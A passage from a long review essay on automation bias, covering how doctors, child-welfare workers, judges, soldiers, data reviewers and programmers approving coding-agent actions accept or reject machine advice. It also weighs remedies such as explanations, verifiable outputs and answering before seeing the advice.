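In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the doctors to rate how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, but doctors who gave higher ratings were not significantly more inclined to treat the two types of patient differently. This is one more reason to doubt that stated trust explains much of people's reliance.

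Following the AI's classification was reasonable at the start. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no medical knowledge to check it against, and nobody had told them whether it had been validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to, but these doctors had such a reason by the sixtieth patient.

Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels attributed to a person. But Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the task with members of the public, without describing the classification as an AI's, and found the same pattern. As with Zwaan's objection, any authoritative label may produce this effect, whether or not it comes from a machine.

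### Do experts do better on their own tasks?

A doctor treating an invented disease can't use her expertise, so we might expect weaker effects when experts do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Some of the literature it discusses reports strong automation bias, and some reports little or none. The results conflicted even for experts in the field using systems that recommend a single option.

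Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that researchers describe their tasks too vaguely and too rarely test systems on the people who would use them. A result from students judging loans may not apply to a cardiologist reading heart tracings, and if the researchers don't explain what the task required, it's hard to tell whether it does.

The survey gives one reason to expect experts to resist bad advice. They can often decide from the raw data, such as a patient's test results, so they depend less on explanations of individual recommendations. The very experienced readers of brain scans fit this account, but Dratsch's very experienced radiologists do not. They also had the image in front of them and were doing a familiar task, so expertise in a subject is evidently not enough by itself to make people resist bad advice.

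Ziadeh and Knoche also note that overloaded users sometimes accept whatever the system recommends and sometimes stop using it, and that researchers don't yet understand why. Doctors dismissing drug alerts without reading them is a familiar example of the second response.

### From written cases to patients

Most of these figures come from studies of written cases or stored images, so no patient could be harmed. A doctor on a ward has more reason to be careful, and she can get more information by examining the patient again, repeating a test or asking a colleague.

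On the other hand, a doctor in practice is interrupted more often and may see fewer errors. In Qazi's study, the group with planted errors received three flawed recommendations out of six, which should have given an attentive doctor some warning. When errors are rare, people may stop looking for them, as Parasuraman's volunteers did when their automated monitor's reliability stayed constant. Doctors in practice could therefore follow wrong advice more or less often than doctors in experiments.

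Sánchez considers Dratsch's error rate, 12 of the last 40 suggestions, far higher than that of systems in clinical use, but Sánchez's review describes an exception. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell how often the system is wrong overall.

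Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models and infectious disease, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. The acceptance rate is not far below the roughly one-third seen in the experiments with language models and ear images. But some of these clinicians might have misread the recording even without the computer.

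*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content.

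That conclusion is too strong. The notes would also be similar if doctors always copied a chatbot that agreed with them, or if they never read it. The trial suggests that the chatbot had no large effect on medical decisions, but the comparison of notes did not single out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

### Lost skill

Using a system may also affect the decisions doctors make without it. Sánchez searched for medical evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted and found only one direct study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

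Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the video. Four centres in Poland introduced such software but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors performed them.

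Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 people that they would previously have found.

The patients may not have been alike, however. Once a centre has the software, somebody decides which patients to examine without it, and those patients may be less likely to have adenomas. Detection was still lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for recorded differences. The season or a change in workload could also have affected the results, and no centre went without AI for comparison.

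Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark something, and so searched less carefully when it was off. The Leeds doctors only fell back towards their original level when they lost their computer's feedback, whereas the Polish doctors appear to have fallen below theirs.

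A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others without it, then have both groups do unaided examinations for several weeks. If the AI group did worse at first but caught up within days, the likely cause would be a habit of attention. If the gap remained, those doctors would probably need retraining.

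## What do officials, judges and soldiers do with machine advice?

Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but officials and judges more often have to predict behaviour, such as whether a parent will harm a child or a defendant will miss a court date, which they cannot verify when they make the decision. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that most studies of automation bias have used diagnostic tasks. Studies of prediction have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Evidence from outside medicine includes both, as well as many cases in which people followed some advice and ignored the rest.

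### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the workers who answer the child abuse hotline decide which families the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which two models calculate from records of welfare, criminal justice and health services. One model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child involved. If a child scores 18 or more on the removal model, the screen also displays a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

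For a time, a technical fault set some of the models' inputs to zero, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They also seemed to notice when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They apparently chose those calls well, because more than half of the investigations led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% for other investigated calls in that range.

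The workers did take some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The workers may have done well without recognising that a score was faulty, because they could still hear the caller and look up the county's records, which contained the correct information. A worker who read about several earlier reports on a family might send an investigator whatever the score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to these records was a key reason for the good results. They add that the workers had learned the job before the score existed, so people hired later may not do as well. Many of the errors were also mild, so even a worker who followed the displayed score would often have made a reasonable decision.

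Workers would have investigated some of those families without the label, so the 57% doesn't measure over-reliance. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial that can separate the effect of a child-protection score from what workers would have done anyway. The software hid the score for a random group of households, and each household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. An earlier trial had randomised by team and day, so a family with several calls was likely to get a score eventually, which made the comparison less clear.

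### Advice that people already agree with

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands would follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when other evidence contradicted it. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. The first group was no more inclined to follow the prediction than the second.

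In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

This selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the algorithm is fair. Suppose a program wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 of every 100 teachers in each of two ethnic groups. If schools dismiss 6 of the 10 wrongly flagged minority teachers and 4 of the 10 from the majority, minority teachers are one and a half times as likely to lose their jobs by mistake. An auditor who tested only the program would find no difference between the groups.

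However, the result may not apply to officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

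Police officers may be selective in a different way. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations didn't affect their trust. An officer who follows advice only when she already agrees with it will make the same decisions she would have made without it. This protects her from the system's errors but stops it from correcting hers, and advice that matches her view may make her more certain of a mistake.

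### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges can depart from the recommendation, and how often they do so varies so much that an average rate would describe few of them. Reformers had hoped that the scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, but one study found no reduction and another found a much smaller one than expected. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that researchers largely attribute these disappointing results to the differences among judges.

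Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew after judges began using scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. By contrast, the hotline workers in Allegheny County became more likely to investigate high-scoring calls about both Black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children.

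A judge may also depart from a score because she has aims other than prediction. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in Virginia, where judges used them for sentencing rather than bail. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that young people reoffend more and so get higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully accept the prediction but think him less to blame because of his age.

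It is hard to tell whether judges improve outcomes when they depart from the algorithm's advice, because nobody can see what the people they detain would have done if released. Suppose a judge detains 100 people whom the algorithm would have released. If 40 of them would have missed their court dates, she may have had good reasons. If only 10 would have, she detained most of them needlessly. The actual number can't be observed, since all 100 were in jail.

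Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who handled similar defendants but differed in how many they released. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

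Judges follow some wrong advice even when no algorithm is involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of courts in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. As with the police officers, the direction of the advice seems to have mattered as much as its source.

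### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Soldiers have made fatal errors both by accepting a machine's output and by rejecting it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft, killing three people. The causes included faulty software and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

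Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, handle such advice. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

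The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They had no general preference for machines. They switched more often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still being tested.

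Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people with a middling background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

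That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the 25% includes people who gave up a wrong answer for a right one. The 16% is also uncertain, since very few participants had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The results for participants who did poorly in practice support the conclusion better. When these participants switched answers after AI advice, they moved to the right one about half the time if they had little background in AI, but almost 70% of the time if they had a lot.

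In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
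| **Practice answers that were correct** | 52% | 77% |
| **Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| **Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all advice** | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows differ mainly because about half of the advice was right and so could not lead anyone to a wrong answer. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

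The last row probably doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. They say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But 702 people played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover all of them. If so, many of the people who "rejected" right advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

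The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five aircraft, so they are a rough measure of skill. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

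The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing (8.5% of rounds, compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life, where testing usually makes a system more reliable. In the experiment, though, the cadets were trusting a label, because the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one.

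### When correcting the machine takes work

Many data workers now check labels that an AI system has suggested instead of writing their own. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this work with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

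Half the participants only had to click "incorrect" when they saw a mistake. The others also had to enter the correct figure. They let more wrong figures through, as we would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

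Having to enter a figure may have discouraged careless rejections as well as useful ones. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the extra step makes people catch 65% of errors instead of 70%, and wrongly reject 22% of correct figures instead of 30%. If 5% of the figures are wrong, then for every 400 figures the step lets through one more error and prevents about 30 mistaken rejections. That is a large improvement in accuracy, but the step does more harm than good if the extra error is worse than the 30 mistaken rejections combined.

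Beck and colleagues also found that people with a more negative attitude to AI did better, mainly because they missed fewer errors. They recommend considering such attitudes when choosing reviewers. But the test favoured sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics might have been the less accurate group, because they also tended to reject correct figures.

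Some errors were hard to catch, whatever the participants' effort or attitude, because spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Participants caught only 31% of these errors, compared with 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, and paying people more is unlikely to help if they don't know what to look for.

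### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. These agents often ask for permission before acting. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

Like any acceptance rate, this figure does not prove over-reliance. If 20 of 1,000 requests would do damage, a programmer who approves 930 may have stopped all 20 or only two. A refusal does not prove that she spotted a danger either, because she may reject a safe command when she would rather solve the problem another way.

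She may also check later. If an edit is easy to undo, it can be more efficient to approve it, run the tests and read all the changes together. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code work without asking in more of their sessions than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Checking later doesn't help with a command that deletes a database, which she needs to catch before it runs.

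The 93% is still a reason to investigate over-reliance. Doctors learned to dismiss drug alerts without reading them, and programmers who see a long run of harmless requests could likewise learn to approve them without reading. A developer could measure this by planting harmful requests in a test environment and comparing how many people approve them with how many would have run the same commands on their own initiative.

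### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. For most of these debts, probably no official was in a position to trust or distrust the computer, although the scheme is often cited as a case of officials trusting a computer too much.

People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office had only their total earnings for a longer period, usually a year. The program divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

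A man might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The program would average his yearly income of $26,000 over the whole year and count $1,000 as earned in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), it would calculate an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though he owed nothing.

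Before Robodebt, staff normally investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the department could use the average to set the debt.

Individual checks became impractical when the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If contacting employers had taken two hours per case, that task alone would have needed more than 1,000 full-time staff. The plan included doing without those staff, and the government's budget had already counted on large savings from the scheme.

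Automation bias, in the usual sense, requires a person who could have checked the output and didn't. Some staff may have accepted the averages too readily, but others saw the problem and could not fix it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the royal commission that later investigated the scheme that she had tried to warn her superiors, including the head of the department, that it was producing false debts. The scheme continued despite her warnings. She might have been able to help in a case she handled herself, if the rules let her look for better evidence, but she could not change how the program calculated everyone else's debt.

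People with more authority had warnings too. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled against such debts in individual cases. The department did not appeal those rulings or change its method. Ministers and senior officials could know the method was in doubt without checking any calculations, so their failure had little to do with how people read advice on a screen.

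In November 2019, the government conceded in court that one such debt was invalid. It later agreed to refund or cancel debts worth more than A$1.7 billion. Training staff to question the computer would have prevented few of these debts, because staff would also have needed pay records, time to read them, and the authority to stop a debt that the records did not support.

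## What makes people better at catching wrong advice?

Anyone can avoid accepting wrong advice by rejecting all advice. A good remedy for over-reliance therefore has to get people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice, or at least do more good than harm.

In the earlier example of 100 invented cases, the user accepted 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which gave her 80 right answers. Suppose the designers add a warning that computers make mistakes, and she becomes more suspicious of every recommendation. She now accepts 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen from 60% to 40%, but she has only 72 right answers: 60 from accepting right recommendations and 12 from rejecting wrong ones. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, rejecting one more percentage point of the right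 ones cancels out the gain from catching four more points of the wrong ones. If the system were right 95% of the time, it would cancel out the gain from catching 19 more points.

### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers hoped that explanations would solve the problem of over-trust, because a user who sees bad reasoning should reject the conclusion. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online, about 100 of whom completed each version of the experiment. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as people working alone. It always showed its recommendation and how confident it was, and some participants also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential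 words or phrases, and for logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant change. Overall accuracy hardly moved because the explanations tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommendation improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were so easy to see that people learned to rely on it less.

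Better explanations did not fix this. When a person rather than software chose which phrases to highlight, accuracy on the reviews did not rise significantly. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, but were no more accurate overall. Of the 25 lower-confidence review recommendations, 18 were right, so people who simply became more doubtful could easily lose as much accuracy as they gained.

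In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and others from a systematically biased one. Regulators had recently called for explanations as a safeguard against AI errors, and about half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which typically highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model.

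| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have slightly worsened the loss or prevented more than half of it. The explanations showed no sign of making clinicians reject the ordinary model's good advice.

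Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced an AI's prediction may add little, even when the prediction itself helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw the highlighting. The second increase was not statistically significant.

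### Explanations that people can check

Highlights on an X-ray show a doctor which areas influenced the model's diagnosis, but she still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the diagnosis is right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations don't reduce overreliance when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes.

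Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the route instead of solving the maze.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no measurable difference to over-reliance. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate overall. The gain in accuracy shows that people did not simply reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

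Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, because people had to trace every step on the maze themselves. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

These results fit the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile. A highlighted route reduces the effort of checking and makes it more likely that a check will find an error. If either change is large enough, a person who was sensibly accepting all the advice now has a reason to check it.

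*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. They also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification. In the five where they did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The other 24 included no clear case of an explanation producing such an improvement.

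That split may be too neat, since Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, already knowing the experiments' results. Their principle still explains why the maze and X-ray experiments had different results, and designers can apply it before they build anything.

If prescribing software recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidney function is 28, and links to the laboratory result and the dosing table, the doctor can check both in seconds. If the software instead reports that kidney function contributed 17.5 points to a risk score, she has nothing to compare the number with. A judge deciding on bail has even less to check, because no explanation can show in advance whether a defendant will come to court.

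Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to judging a single recommendation. The maze example supports this view, since a legal route to the exit proves the answer right however the software found it. But an unfaithful explanation can still mislead a user about later advice, as happened to the doctor in the earlier example who expected the dose to rise once her patient's kidneys recovered.

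### Reasons, sources and doubt from language models

Language models explain their answers by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared its answers in advance so they could vary whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources.

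Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Adding either one also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

The doctors in an earlier experiment reacted differently to sources, accepting 65% of wrong advice that came with a citation and 8% of wrong advice without one. This may be because a source protects readers only if it is relevant and they open it. Otherwise, it just makes the answer look well researched. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people rarely clicked on the links in a language model's answers. Designers who add sources should therefore measure how often users open them, and could show the supporting sentence beside the claim so that users don't have to click.

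People also relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. As models learn to write more consistently, even their wrong answers may contain fewer contradictions.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of answer from GPT-4. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

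| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single diagnosis** | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| **Ranked list** | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The reasoning group also received more accurate advice. It still did significantly better than the other two GPT-4 groups after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right. The difference was not significant when they looked only at cases in which the diagnoses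 and explanations were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The reasoning may have persuaded radiologists to accept more right answers, which is useful but doesn't help them catch wrong ones.

The ranked list did worst, even though it showed people alternatives. Each format produced errors in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that putting a diagnosis first can influence people as much as recommending it alone.

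Designers can also mark uncertainty in a model's answers, by highlighting the uncertain parts or adding words such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues report that earlier experiments found some of these methods helpful and others not. Such signals are useful only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong and the user has some way to find a better one.

### Making users think first

A cognitive forcing function is an interface rule that makes users think before they can accept advice. Hospitals use checklists and pauses for the same purpose, to prevent mistakes in diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such rules on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, but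 its advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

One rule made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third hid it until they clicked a button. The comparison group saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In some cases, they also saw the AI's confidence level when it was unsure. The table shows the results for finding the ingredient to replace.

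| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Right when the advice was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Right over all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly helped people resist wrong advice, although they still did worse than people with no AI on the meals where the advice was wrong. Their accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so they must have done slightly worse when the advice was right. The figures imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing made people in this experiment rely less on right advice.

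Over 100 meals, forcing would therefore produce about five more right answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, forcing would produce one more right answer where the AI was wrong and nearly five fewer where it was right. Forcing makes the most sense where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

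The benefit is clear for only one part of the task. When Buçinca and colleagues counted whether people had chosen both the ingredient and its best replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

Forcing is also reputed to be unpopular. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the advice was wrong if they were using systems they liked and trusted less. But average ratings for liking and trust were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences were not significant. People did find the forcing systems significantly more complex. A 30-second wait may also be more irritating to a doctor who faces it 40 times a day than to someone paid $2.50 for a short online study.

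The researchers also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait found both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people low in the trait, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at just finding the ingredient. Forcing may get most people to look again, but some may not go on to the harder step of finding the best replacement.

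### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking users for their own answer first is probably the easiest forcing rule to add to a real system. The recommendation can't influence their first judgement, and if it differs from their answer, they have a reason to read the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the advice after deciding alone. In their own experiment, this rule did not differ significantly from making users wait for the advice or click a button to see it.

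Requiring people to answer before they see the advice does not always stop them from accepting wrong advice. In the study of ear images described earlier, clinicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct diagnosis, they abandoned it in about 30% of cases. The rule could also increase under-reliance if people defend an answer because they have committed to it. And a doctor in a hurry can type anything to unlock the advice.

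Because the software records both answers, the order also lets a hospital count how often its doctors change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they change a wrong answer to a right one.

### A traffic light for doctors

In Qazi's 2025 trial, doctors trained in using AI still scored about 14 points lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. The team then looked for a remedy that would direct doctors' attention to doubtful cases without making them suspicious of every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026.

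The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and coloured light that rated the recommendation for each case.

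According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating sets the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 60%, 80% and 85% would average 75% and produce a red light. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% would average 95% and produce an orange one. A green light still comes with a standard safety warning.

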